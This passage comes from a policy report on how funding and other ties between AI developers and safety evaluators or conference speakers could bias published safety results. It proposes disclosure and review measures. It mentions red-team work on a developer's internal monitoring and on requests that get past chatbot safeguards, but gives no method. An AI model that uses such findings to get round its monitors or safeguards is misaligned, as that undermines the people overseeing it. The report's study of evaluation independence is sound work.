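METR may have a similar tie through a different donor. Its list includes grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs that fund and led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has lowered its score three times, so having an Anthropic investor as its main donor has not prevented SaferAI from criticizing the company.

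Bass's third step is an inference about motive, and the replies to it are only partly convincing. Moskovitz said the shares bring "no personal benefit", but a charity whose shares rise can give more to the groups it supports. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. That may be correct, but Good Ventures is still its main funder.

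The inference is also weak. Bass argues that many of METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did, yet the foundation's tax filing lists shares in hundreds of other companies. The claim that METR can't risk embarrassing Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with METR's conduct. Besides criticising the August risk report, it sent a staff member to attack Anthropic's internal monitoring for three weeks in early 2026 and reported several new vulnerabilities. This doesn't prove that METR is impartial, because nobody knows what it would have published with different donors.

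None of the records supports Bass's further claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR states in its conflict-of-interest policy that it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company.

If a donor's shares are a problem, the problem is bigger for Epoch than for METR. Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million, or about 96%, of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch lists an amount. That includes $22.7 million in October 2026. As with METR, this shows where the money came from, not whether it changed a result.

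Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced grants, but Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy Summary* treats possible gains for family members as a conflict.

### What would make an evaluator independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, for reasons that have little to do with donors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant could not normally audit a company after living with or dating the people being audited. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to officials who supervise banks from inside,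 but Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

This objection is harder to answer than Bass's, because new donors would not solve it. An evaluator with plenty of money still needs permission to test an unreleased model, and it might not be invited back after a harsh report. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to developers' internal teams, to be used "where appropriate", and developers currently decide when that is.

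Evaluators have begun to write standards for themselves. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency. These aims can conflict, since a developer may offer better access to an evaluator that agrees to publish less.

METR's practices suggest terms that a standard could require. An evaluator could refuse company money and publish the value of any free tokens it receives. It could insist on seeing the unredacted version of any report it reviews. It could keep the right to state its conclusions and to say where redactions matter, as METR did in November. It could also show how its opinion changed after the developer responded. When METR (2026) revised its review of an Anthropic risk report in May, it published both versions with an appendix explaining the differences.

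A standard would also have to define what a developer can legitimately keep secret. Canada's AI safety institute, in a piece summarised by its British counterpart, UK AISI, argues for as much openness as possible but would let evaluators withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards. Commercial sensitivity alone would not fit that principle, but Anthropic's concern about giving rivals a roadmap might if faster progress is itself dangerous.

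## How should a review treat ties that differ in kind?

Suppose five researchers bring the same result to a conference. Each tested an optional safeguard on a chatbot from the imaginary developer Larkspur, using 1,000 requests for dangerous help. Without the safeguard, the chatbot answered 200 of the requests. With it, the chatbot answered only 40, so the safeguard cut harmful answers by 80%. The researchers have different ties to the company:

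- The engineer works for Larkspur.
- The professor has a $300,000 grant from Larkspur, with no conditions on how to spend it.
- The evaluator tested the chatbot before its release for a fee of $150,000, under a contract that gives Larkspur pre-publication review.
- The student used $4,000 of free Larkspur credits.
- The analyst works for a non-profit that takes nothing from Larkspur, but the non-profit's main donor owns $50 million of Larkspur's shares.

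An organiser could require the same disclosure from all five, exclude anyone whose tie is above some threshold, or choose a response to suit each tie.

### One disclosure rule for everyone

A single disclosure rule is easy to apply because reviewers don't have to judge individual presenters. It also treats a famous professor and an unknown student alike. But a professor and an evaluator might both disclose "funding from Larkspur" even if the professor was free to publish a failure the next day and the evaluator had to show it to Larkspur first. An audience needs to know about that difference, and a list of company names does not reveal it.

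The rule's wording also determines who falls outside it. ASCO requires researchers to disclose company money that reaches them through a contractor or, if they know about it, through their university. A similar rule for AI would cover a student whose department received the credits. But ASCO requires disclosure only of ties to for-profit healthcare companies and exempts charities and foundations, so the analyst would have nothing to declare under an equivalent rule.

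Organisers need disclosure because they can't respond to ties they don't know about. But disclosure alone is probably not enough, since it changed readers' judgements so little in the trials with doctors and peer reviewers.

### Exclusion above a threshold

The conference could instead exclude anyone who had received more than $10,000, including grants, from a developer in the past year. That rule would exclude the engineer, the professor and the evaluator, but let the student and the analyst speak. Yet Larkspur has very little control over the professor's study, while it could end the student's project by switching off the credits.

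With a payment threshold, speakers know in advance whether they qualify, and no committee can make an exception for a famous speaker. The size of a payment is also relevant, since people have more reason to please a company that gives them more. But a threshold measures only this motive, not other aspects of the tie.

Excluding everyone with ties to a developer could remove many of the people who know the subject. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of developers, notes that many experts on the most advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) discuss evaluators who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. They think it would be impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone with past connections to a developer, because so few people have the expertise.

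### What the tie lets the developer do

A graded response starts from the developer's power over the work. Larkspur could use a tie in five ways, and each could produce a misleading 80%:

- It could choose the question, for instance by paying for a test of blunt requests when the safeguard's weakness is requests disguised as fiction.
- It could limit access, giving a researcher two days with the chatbot when it takes two weeks to find a way past the safeguard.
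- It could shape the analysis. Suppose that with the safeguard on, the chatbot answered 40 requests in full and another 60 in part, and that without it there were only full answers. If partial answers don't count as harmful, the cut is 80%. If they do, harmful answers fell from 200 to 100, and the cut is 50%.
- It could approve the text, and remove a sentence about failures in Swahili or delay the paper until after the product launch.
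- It could reward the author later with another grant, a contract or a job. An author who hopes for one may choose the kinder of two reasonable descriptions.

Different kinds of ties call for different remedies. Charnock and colleagues similarly match remedies to the ties that evaluators have with developers. An evaluator who has to wait before joining the developer has less reason to write a lenient report in the hope of a job. Rotating evaluators between assessments reduces the effect of friendships with the developer's staff, but the newcomers have to learn the company's systems. Neither measure would help if the company could rewrite the report.

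The closest working model is ASCO's plan for its education sessions. Staff choose a remedy according to the risk of bias, considering the breadth of the topic, the number and type of the speaker's ties, and the peer review behind the content. ASCO keeps complete discretion over the remedy, so speakers cannot predict what a given tie will lead to. An AI conference could be more predictable by publishing the questions it will ask and the usual response to each answer.

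Speakers can describe a tie in terms of these powers in a few sentences. *IBIB* (2026) compares 11 AI systems for businesses, and all its authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems. They disclose that several of the 11 belong to competitors and that none is Iterate's own. Iterate paid the full $245.99 for running the systems. No supplier gave the authors credits, discounts or early access, and none saw the manuscript before publication. Readers therefore know that the tested companies had no power over the study, and that the authors' employer benefits if its competitors score badly. The drawback of withholding the manuscript is that suppliers could not point out mistakes before publication.

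### ASCO's test for company control

The power to approve the text is the easiest to check, because it usually appears in a contract. ASCO has a short test for it, which it wrote to identify the promotional talks that drug companies pay doctors to give. A talk counts if it meets any one of three conditions:

1. The company has a contractual right to dictate or control the content.
2. The company makes the slides and has final approval of the content and edits.
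3. The company expects the speaker to act as its agent or spokesperson, mainly to spread information about itself or its products.

A company can still check the slides for legal or regulatory compliance, as long as the speaker keeps control of the scientific content and is not acting as the company's spokesperson.

Suppose Larkspur's lawyers read the evaluator's slides and delete the exact wording of a request that still gets past the safeguard, because anyone in the audience could copy it. This is close to a compliance check, as long as the evaluator can still report that such requests exist and how often they succeed. If the lawyers instead delete the statement that the safeguard failed in Swahili, they have changed the finding. If the contract lets them require that deletion, Larkspur controls the content even if it has never used the power. An organiser can therefore apply the test by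 reading the contract, without reconstructing private meetings.

An employer usually has this control over its engineer's talk anyway. Whether the engineer is also speaking as Larkspur's agent depends on the occasion. An exhibition-hall talk about a safeguard is mainly product information, even if a refereed paper on the same safeguard is mainly research.

The line between compliance and content is harder to draw in AI than in medicine because a dangerous detail can itself be the finding. If one short phrase defeats a safeguard every time, a talk that omits the phrase is much less convincing. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. MSK (2026), a New York cancer hospital, is stricter and gives companies that support its courses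 no approval rights over the content. An AI conference that copied this wording might deny developers even the right to remove instructions for an attack.

ASCO's test counts company-made slides only if the company also has final approval. Larkspur could therefore write the professor's slides and invite any changes, relying on the professor being too busy to make them, and the slides would not count. The test also does not cover who chose the 1,000 requests or who can switch off the student's credits. It works well for one of the five powers, but an organiser needs other questions for the other four.

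### A response for each speaker

The table is original to this report, and no conference uses it. "Yes" means that Larkspur has the power, whether or not it has used it.

| Speaker | Choose the question? | Limit access? | Shape the analysis? | Approve the text? | Reward later? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Review the slides, require the number of tests, and add an independent discussant |
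| Professor with unrestricted grant | No | No | No | No | Yes, by renewing the grant | State the grant aloud, and how much of the laboratory's budget it covers |
| Paid evaluator | Yes | Yes | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Yes, with another contract | Read the contract, review the slides, and list redactions; if Larkspur can change the conclusions, no talk until it gives up that right |
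| Student with free credits | No | Yes | No | No | Possibly, with a job | State the credits and any conditions on them |
| Analyst at non-profit | No | No | No | No | Only the donor can | Name the donor and the shares, and state whether the donor chose the project |

The professor has received far more money than the student, but the review treats them similarly because neither has given Larkspur any say in the result. How it treats the evaluator depends on a few lines of the contract. If those lines allow redactions only of trade secrets and attack instructions, the evaluator lists the redactions and gives the talk.

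The size of a grant still matters because a laboratory may depend on it. A $300,000 grant is 75% of the budget of a laboratory that spends $400,000, and 3% of the budget of one that spends $10 million. The first laboratory might have to dismiss staff if it displeased Larkspur and lost the grant. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that AEF-1, the standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, requires them to disclose financial dependence. If a developer provides most of a laboratory's budget, the organiser could review the professor's slides as well.

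Adjusting the talk will not fix some ties. Suppose Larkspur promised the evaluator a $50,000 bonus if harmful answers fell by at least 75%. The evaluator would have had a reason to stop looking for attacks once the cut reached 80%, and no change to the slides could make up for the attacks nobody tried. Charnock and colleagues list pay that does not depend on the outcome as one of the minimum conditions for an independent evaluator. A conference could refuse such a talk, and also one whose speaker is not allowed to say whether the company removed anything.

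The engineer is the difficult case, because Larkspur has all five powers and ACCME would not let a Larkspur employee speak. One reason to allow the talk anyway is that the audience can question someone who knows the work, but this is only useful if the engineer is allowed to answer. The organiser could therefore ask Larkspur to confirm in writing before the meeting that the engineer may discuss how many tests Larkspur ran and what went wrong in them.

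The table records only formal powers, but a company can influence people without any. Better wording would not fix this weakness. If a Larkspur manager mentioned over dinner that the next round of grants would go to "constructive" researchers, the professor's row would still have four entries of "No".

### How a reviewer could look for problems

To find what needs adjusting in a talk, a conference could copy the process used for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a set of recommendations on protecting AI systems. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to developers, and two of them are founders who own part of it. Their disclosure statement lists the recommendations that could bring Irregular more business, such as new protocols for auditing AI companies. The research organisation RAND then sent the statement to reviewers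 with no financial interest in the outcome. It asked them whether the design of the interviews, workshop and scoring could have favoured the authors with conflicts, and whether the recommendations were in proportion to the evidence.

Gekker and colleagues justify this by citing research that reviewers scrutinise work more closely when told about conflicts. The large trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* found no such effect on scores, so the specific questions are probably the more useful part of the process. For the engineer's talk, a reviewer could ask whether the choice of the 1,000 requests favoured Larkspur, and whether "80%" appears on any slide without the test conditions.

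### Changing a safety talk

The speaker can address selective reporting by telling the audience how many tests the company ran. The engineer might say that Larkspur ran 12 versions of the test and that the cut ranged from 35% to 80%. The speaker should also say which tests the talk leaves out, and why. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators who keep refining a test record every version, what they changed, why they changed it, and the effect on the results. The network is a group of governments that includes the UK, the US and Japan. The document does not cover tests of safeguards, but the same record would be useful for them.

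A speaker can count only the tests they know about. Another team at Larkspur may have run five more that the engineer has never heard of, and nobody outside the company could check. If Larkspur refuses to give a number, the slide could say that the number is secret. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluators be able to report "insufficient evidence" as an audit finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information.

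Listing redactions addresses the power to approve the text. The evaluator would say what kind of material is missing, who removed it and whether the conclusion depends on it. Otherwise, if the report doesn't mention Swahili, the audience may assume that nothing happened in Swahili. As with METR's reports, the audience still has to trust the evaluator's judgement that a redaction was harmless.

The simplest change is to narrow the claim. "Our safeguard stops 80% of harmful answers" could become "the safeguard cut full answers from 200 to 40 in 1,000 English requests to Larkspur 3." According to the International Network's guidance, evaluators who define exactly what they are measuring before they start also fix the limits of what they can claim afterwards. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, proposes that evaluators always report the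 model they tested and its settings, the method and the uncertainty in the result. Narrowing the claim corrects an exaggerated conclusion but not a badly chosen set of requests, and precise wording may even lead readers to trust a poor test more than they should.

Sharing logs lets other researchers check choices made in the analysis. The logs would contain every request, the chatbot's answer and its grade. Another researcher could read the 60 partial answers, decide that half a recipe for nerve gas is harmful, and report a cut of 50%. Sharing logs is especially useful when one AI model grades another's answers. The International Network advises evaluators to check such grades against human judgements on a sample. But the logs contain only the requests that somebody chose to send. If the logs include working attacks, the organiser could show them only to two or three specialists under a confidentiality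 agreement.

An independent discussant is a specialist who reads the paper beforehand and speaks for a few minutes after the talk. The discussant could mention a competing safeguard that did better, or point out that 80% of a small risk may matter less than 20% of a large one. This addresses one-sided framing, which listeners often miss. Discussants can't comment on data the company has withheld. They may also have ties of their own, which could give them a reason to be harsh if they work for a rival developer or kind if they hope to join Larkspur. No trial appears to have tested whether discussants change what an audience believes, so the case for them rests on common sense.

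After these changes, the engineer's main slide might read:

> The safeguard reduced full answers from 200 to 40 in 1,000 English requests to Larkspur 3. If partial answers are also counted, the reduction was 50%. This was the best result from 12 tests. Larkspur removed the wording of two attacks from this talk.

This takes about 20 seconds to read aloud. It promotes the safeguard less effectively, but a customer or a government could make a better decision with it.

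### Does this punish sound work?

The professor could reasonably complain that announcing Larkspur's grant will make people doubt a good study. The doctors in the experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues reacted this way even to strong trials. Some skepticism is fair, but a listener who applies it equally to everyone disregards good evidence.

A conference can reduce the stigma by asking every speaker for most of this information. Researchers without company ties also run 12 tests and present the best one, so every speaker's slides should state the number of tests and the model version. Only the extra steps, such as slide review and a discussant, would then depend on the tie. Those steps should produce facts about the study rather than general warnings about company money. For example, a statement that Larkspur had no say in the professor's analysis makes the study more credible.

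### Would developers withdraw their help?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that outside evaluators need access to developers' models and permission to test them. A developer that dislikes a conference's questions might tell its evaluators not to attend or give fewer credits to students. The public would then learn less about the models.

The risk depends on what the organiser demands. Larkspur loses very little if the evaluator only has to state that Larkspur could redact the talk, but it may well refuse a demand for the full logs of an unreleased model. It makes sense for the organiser to ask first about the terms of the tie, and to demand data only for claims that depend on it.

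Some of the talks that would disappear may be the least informative. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may be more willing to commission occasional reviews when they expect a favourable result. An evaluator whose contract forbids any mention of redactions probably has less to tell an audience. But it would be a real loss if a developer cut off a critical researcher and used the conference's rules as an excuse.

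Legal protection for researchers would weaken this threat. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, or legal protection for people who test AI systems in the public interest. A safe harbour would let the student keep testing the public chatbot without fearing a lawsuit. It would not help the evaluator, who needs Larkspur's permission to see a model before release.

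### Does it interfere with academic freedom?

Some researchers would regard any review of their slides as an intrusion. Callender, in *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)?*, divides research freedom into the freedom to choose a topic, choose a method, reach one's own conclusions and decide whether to publish. He discusses bans on company money at universities, which go much further than a conference review. In 2007, when the University of California considered refusing research money from tobacco companies, a council of its academic senate voted 43 to 4 against the ban, citing academic freedom.

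Callender argues that such bans can be compatible with academic freedom, because scholars undermine the purpose of that freedom when they use it to defend taking money from companies that spread disinformation. Universities already limit research by letting ethics boards reject studies and administrators refuse grants whose conditions would take control of the results away from the researcher.

A conference that asks for a narrower claim leaves the professor free to study anything and publish elsewhere. But a reviewer who dislikes a result might use the process to soften it. The organiser could prevent much of this by allowing reviewers to request missing facts and point out where the slides go beyond the paper, but not to demand a different conclusion. The same limit should apply when the result is alarming. If the professor had found that the safeguard made the chatbot more dangerous, the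 reviewer would ask the same questions about the number of tests.

Callender's argument also raises a problem for the graded response. The professor gets lenient treatment in the table because the professor kept control of the study. Callender thinks this control is not enough, because it does not prevent industrial selection, in which a company funds people who already agree with it. Reviewing the professor's slides more strictly would not help, as there may be nothing wrong with them. The bias is in the choice of who received grants, so a conference has to look for it across the programme, for instance by counting how many of its safety talks each developer supports.

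### The philosophers' open letter

Academics argued publicly about several of these questions in July 2026. Two philosophers of science, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require authors to disclose their ties to industry. UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) quotes O'Connor as saying that connections between industry and philosophy had grown greatly in five years. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender explain that technology companies now pay for much research on AI ethics through laboratories, fellowships and consulting, and that philosophy has almost no norms about disclosing this. One exception is the journal Philosophy of Science, which requires a competing interest declaration from all authors.

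The letter's list of ties is broader than those of most AI conferences. According to the extract in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026), it includes unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with a company's employees, as well as jobs, grants and investments. So the student with free credits would have to disclose them.

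Kumar, who criticises other parts of the letter, explains in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* why disclosure is useful even for philosophical arguments, which readers might seem able to judge for themselves. An author can leave out an important question, or spend pages on weak objections and two sentences on strong ones, and readers cannot easily see these choices. The same is true of a safety paper with public code, since rerunning the code will not reveal the tests that the author decided not to write.

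Kumar mainly objects that industry money is a minor problem in philosophy. Kumar says that most writing on AI ethics is already critical of AI, and that an article attacking AI is more likely to get published than one praising it. On this view, a few enthusiasts with company money would make the field slightly more balanced. Callender replied in the comments on the post that industry-funded research on tobacco and climate was also in the minority, yet companies used it to great effect in hearings and the media. Kumar doesn't count papers, so we can't easily tell how lopsided the field is. But Kumar is right that a career can depend on finding problems. A safety researcher known for alarming results also has a secondary interest, which is another reason to ask everyone how many tests they ran.

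#### Personal relationships

Kumar thinks that compulsory disclosure of close personal relationships is too broad. Publishing such details would also expose the other person, who has not written a paper. Another commenter suggested that journals could collect the information and give it to readers only on request. But a speaker whose spouse runs Larkspur's safety team plainly has an interest in the 80%, and a form that covers only the speaker's own income would miss it.

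A conference could ask speakers to tell the organiser in confidence about partners and close family. The organiser would then decide whether the talk needs a review, and the audience would hear only that the speaker has "a family connection to Larkspur". Reviewers at NeurIPS already report family ties privately. Friendships are harder to handle because nearly everyone in a small field has friends at a developer, so requiring people to list them all would produce long forms with little useful information.

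#### Old papers and old trips

许 (2026) reports more than 200 signatures on the letter in *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系*, a Chinese newspaper article. The article describes a proposed standard checklist that journals would publish with each article. The letter also urges journals to add disclosures to articles they have already published and have a policy on failures to disclose, with corrections or retractions where necessary.

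Kumar objects that retroactive disclosure applies a new norm to work submitted under an old one, and that a correction may be enough when an author fails to disclose. These are separate questions. Adding a note to an old article gives readers useful information and need not accuse the author, but retracting the article because its author broke a rule that did not exist at the time would be unfair. The easiest course for a conference is to apply new rules only to new talks and let past speakers add a disclosure to their recordings.

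The philosopher Patrick Lin, who also has industry ties and signed the letter, said it would probably be impossible to work out who had paid for 20 years of conference trips. Callender answered that paid travel was one of the most famous ways drug companies won over doctors, although an ordinary conference trip is not a lavish holiday. A 36-month cut-off, which NeurIPS uses, removes most of Lin's problem. Another commenter proposed that each author keep a public register of interests and link to it from every paper. Speakers would then have to update only one list, as they do at ASCO.

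Others worried more about what would come next. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, accepted disclosure but asked whether journals would later refuse industry-funded papers. Callender said the letter's authors wanted only transparency, though he personally supports cutting ties in special cases such as tobacco. Kumar finds this unconvincing, because someone who believed that AI companies resembled tobacco companies would want the funding to stop. AI conferences would face the same suspicion, and could reduce it by publishing in advance how they will respond to each kind of tie, including the few cases that lead to exclusion.

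#### Foundations

The dispute about foundations matters most for the analyst. Kumar argues that the letter focuses on companies and leaves out the Mellon Foundation, which dominates humanities funding and has prioritized social justice in all its grants since 2020. By Kumar's account, the letter's call for disclosure covers all outside funding, so the disagreement is mainly about emphasis. Kumar discloses that the essay had support from the John Templeton Foundation, among others. From the other political direction, Mich Ciurria argues in *UnKoch My Philosophy Department* that research projects funded by the Koch Foundation show a right-wing bias.

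In AI, a foundation's interests can overlap with a developer's. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that a supposedly independent UN panel had close ties to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. A rule limited to payments from developers would not reveal these ties. FAccT's 2023 rules would have done better, because they covered grants from non-profit and public bodies as well as companies.

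A foundation may also want a particular result for reasons unrelated to shares. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. Lin pointed out that the journal *Science* requires authors to disclose personal beliefs, including religious and political ones, that might interfere with unbiased publication. Few conferences would want to collect such disclosures, and they would be difficult to check.

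An organiser can avoid asking about beliefs by asking every funder the same questions it asks Larkspur. It can ask whether the donor chose the analyst's project, saw the draft or had a right to change it, and whether the non-profit will need the donor's money again next year. A donor who wants AI development to stop could use these powers as easily as one who owns $50 million of Larkspur's shares.

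## Who would carry out such a review at a large AI conference?

Someone has to ask speakers these questions and check their answers. The SAGES task force never reviewed more than 93 presentations in a year. By comparison, ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 papers from 24,661 submissions and held 10 tutorials, 6 invited talks and 44 workshops.

### How much work would it be?

If two people each spent two hours checking a presentation against its paper, reviewing everything ICML accepted would take about 26,200 hours, or a year of full-time work for 13 people.

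The conference could instead look only at papers with a company author. Bosten and Kleinberg's figure for language-processing papers, 27.65%, would give

6,552 × 0.2765 ≈ 1,812 papers.

SAGES reviewed 28% of the presentations with disclosed ties in 2012 and 49% in 2013. Applied to ICML's 1,812 papers, those shares would leave about 510 to 890 presentations to review. Someone would first have to sort all the papers, which would take about 300 hours at ten minutes each.

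A narrower review would cover the most prominent talks and safety claims about named products. ICML scheduled 42 one-hour sessions of 15-minute talks, or 168 talks. Invited talks and tutorials bring the total to 184 presentations, of which about 51 would have a company author. Sorting those as SAGES did would leave between 14 and 25.

Nobody has counted the safety claims, but three of the 42 sessions had safety or alignment in their titles. If the same share of all accepted papers concerned safety, there would be 468 safety papers, about 129 of them with a company author. Many of those 129 would not be about a named product, so the figure is probably too high. Adding the 51 prominent talks gives a total of 180.

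Volunteers are hard to find. NeurIPS invited 1,021 people to judge its 2026 workshop proposals, mostly from its lists of top past reviewers, and recruited 353. The last column below assumes that the same share of invitees would agree and that each volunteer would check two presentations.

| What the conference reviews | Presentations | Hours | Invitations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything it accepted | 6,552 | 26,200 | 19,000 |
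| Papers with a company author and a relevant tie | 510 to 890 | 2,000 to 3,600 | 1,500 to 2,600 |
| Prominent talks and safety papers with a company author | 180 | 720 | 520 |

The narrow review looks manageable, since NeurIPS had 641 ethics reviewers in 2025. Reviewing every paper would mean inviting nearly as many people as the conference had technical reviewers, soon after those reviewers had finished with the papers.

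These figures are rough, since the 27.65% comes from language processing and counts only authors' affiliations. Many company papers also have little to do with a product. For example, Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026) lists more than 130 accepted papers, including one on models of animal sounds. But SAGES's shares may be too low for a conference where so many talks concern general-purpose models.

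The estimate also leaves out workshops. If each of ICML's 44 workshops had six invited talks, that would add 264 talks, more than the total number of orals. The workshop organisers would probably have to review them.

The work of a full review would also grow with the conference. ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before, according to *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. The number of talks should grow more slowly, because rooms and hours limit it.

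### Getting disclosures and slides in time

NeurIPS receives funding statements only with the final papers. In 2025, these were due on 23 October and the conference opened at the start of December, which left between five and six weeks for review. That is probably enough time for 180 presentations, but it would be tight for 890.

The conference could not easily add time before acceptance. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) explains that giving authors one more chance to reply would have added weeks and derailed the planning. A slide review could avoid this problem by starting after acceptance. ICML could start sooner than NeurIPS because its authors disclose conflicts at submission.

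Conflict-of-interest review can also work alongside anonymous reviewing. At the Academic Surgical Congress (2025), an American research meeting, authors disclose their ties when they submit an abstract. Reviewers judge the abstract without knowing who wrote it, while a separate committee examines the ties. An AI conference could divide the work the same way.

Slides are harder to obtain. ICML speakers present from their own laptops and check in five minutes before the session, so the conference may never have a copy. Many researchers finish their slides the night before, so a rule requiring earlier submission would fail.

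STOC has shown that a conference can require presentation material early. For its 2027 meeting, every submission needs a 20-to-30-minute video of an author explaining the work. AI tools have made it easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and the committee feared talks by people who could not answer basic questions. Papers were due by 2 November 2026 and videos by 16 November. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

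The STOC committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, which would mean 400 to 800 hours of video. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The conference will not publish the videos, so authors can record them on Zoom without much polish. Authors can ask for an exception.

STOC calls these policies experiments, and the meeting is not until June 2027, so it is too early to know whether the videos improve the talks. The videos also test whether authors understand their work, a test that a company's engineer would normally pass easily. But the rule is much more demanding than a slide review would be, because everyone who submits to STOC must make a video, whereas ICML could ask for one from about 51 accepted speakers. A recording would also let reviewers hear claims that do not appear on the slides, though the speaker could still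 say something different at the conference.

A conference would need a penalty for speakers who don't send their slides. NeurIPS already reserves the right to turn an oral presentation into a poster if the speaker fails to appear, and it could do the same if the slides are missing.

### Secret evidence and reviewers with ties

A reviewer can compare an engineer's slides with the paper, but may be unable to check a result from an unreleased model. Confidentiality rules would help only a little, because few developers would show such a model to an outside reviewer who might join a competitor the next year.

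The conference could at least require speakers to state which results nobody outside the company has been able to check. NeurIPS similarly expects authors to submit code that runs, or to explain why they can't. Such a rule would not make the results more reliable, but the audience would know which ones to treat with caution.

The reviewers may also have company ties. In the social media study, 30% of named reviewers had recent ones. If the same share of volunteers had to step aside, the narrow review would need about 740 invitations instead of 520. Some of those volunteers could still review talks about companies that don't compete with their funder.

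NeurIPS's conflict rules for papers would not flag a reviewer whose laboratory depends on a grant from a developer, because researchers are not required to list grants in their profiles.

### Developers as sponsors and organisers

The conference that decides whether to review developers' talks also depends on companies for money. NeurIPS calls exhibitors' funds "essential to the continued success of the conference" and uses part of them to help students and other researchers who could not otherwise attend. A dispute with a large exhibitor could therefore hurt students and researchers who are not involved in it.

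Developers contribute staff and tools as well. One of the two general chairs of NeurIPS 2025 worked for Meta, and one of the program chairs worked for Google DeepMind. Before the ICML 2026 deadline, authors could get feedback from an AI tool made by Google Research, according to a post on ICML's blog by two Google researchers and the conference's program chairs. Google was also a top-level sponsor of ICML that year, took part in 27 workshops and gave several Expo sessions.

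None of this shows that anyone favoured a company. Large conferences need experienced organisers, and many of those people work in industry.

Some rules limit what sponsors can do. The clearest is ACL's, which bars sponsors from having any say in the programme. FAccT (2023) reviewed its own sponsorship policy, including conflicts of interest and ways to limit sponsors' influence. NeurIPS requires program chairs to declare the same conflicts as reviewers.

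These rules cover decisions about particular papers and speakers, but they do not clearly cover policy decisions, such as whether a company's safety talks need review. A chair employed by a developer should stay out of that decision, just as they would for a colleague's paper.

### A standing committee

The Academic Surgical Congress has a permanent conflict-of-interest committee. Its disclosure form asks authors with company ties to suggest how to manage those ties, which saves the committee some work. The committee then decides whether there is a conflict, and the program chairs email the speaker with any required steps. These can include changing the talk or submitting it early for review.

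Session moderators learn which speakers the committee reviewed. If a moderator notices commercial bias, they report it and ask the speaker to explain during the session. If a moderator has a relevant tie, a co-moderator without one leads the discussion. Attendees can report bias afterwards, and the committee investigates serious concerns.

An AI conference could adopt these procedures without adopting the congress's ban on authors who own or work for medical companies. If it paid reviewers $100 an hour, the narrow review would cost $72,000, plus a coordinator. ICML had 22,789 people registered in person or online when it opened, so the $72,000 comes to about $3 per person. It is also less than one Diamond exhibitor pays. Registration fees would be a better source of funding than a sponsor's donation, because a developer could threaten to withdraw the donation.

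The committee would catch claims that go beyond the paper and slides that omit the test conditions. It would miss unpublished tests, and it would have no reason to examine a speaker who hid a tie to industry.

### Random audits

An audit could find some of those hidden ties. The conference would pick talks at random, including talks by people who declared nothing, and compare the speakers' disclosures with their CVs, company announcements and acknowledgments in earlier papers. It could also ask for funding contracts and watch recordings for claims that were not in the approved slides.

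If a conference audited 10% of speakers, a speaker with a hidden tie would have a 10% chance of selection. Over five such conferences, the chance of at least one audit would be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

That might be enough to make people fill in the form carefully. Random selection would also let the conference estimate how often speakers leave out ties. If 20 of 200 audited speakers had left one out, the estimate would be roughly 6% to 14%. The true rate would be higher, because auditors cannot find a tie that left no public trace.

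AI conferences have shown that they can enforce rules on a large scale. *ICML disqualifies 497 papers over AI misuse* (Choi, 2026) reports that ICML barred the papers, about 2% of submissions, after finding that participants had used AI in peer review against the rules. But ICML had the reviews in its own system, and it does not have professors' consulting contracts, so an audit of industry ties would be slower and would find less.

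The conference would have to pay for audits, and 200 audits at three hours each would take 600 hours. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process with approval from an ethics board, so it could study audits in a similar way.

### Registers and companies' lists

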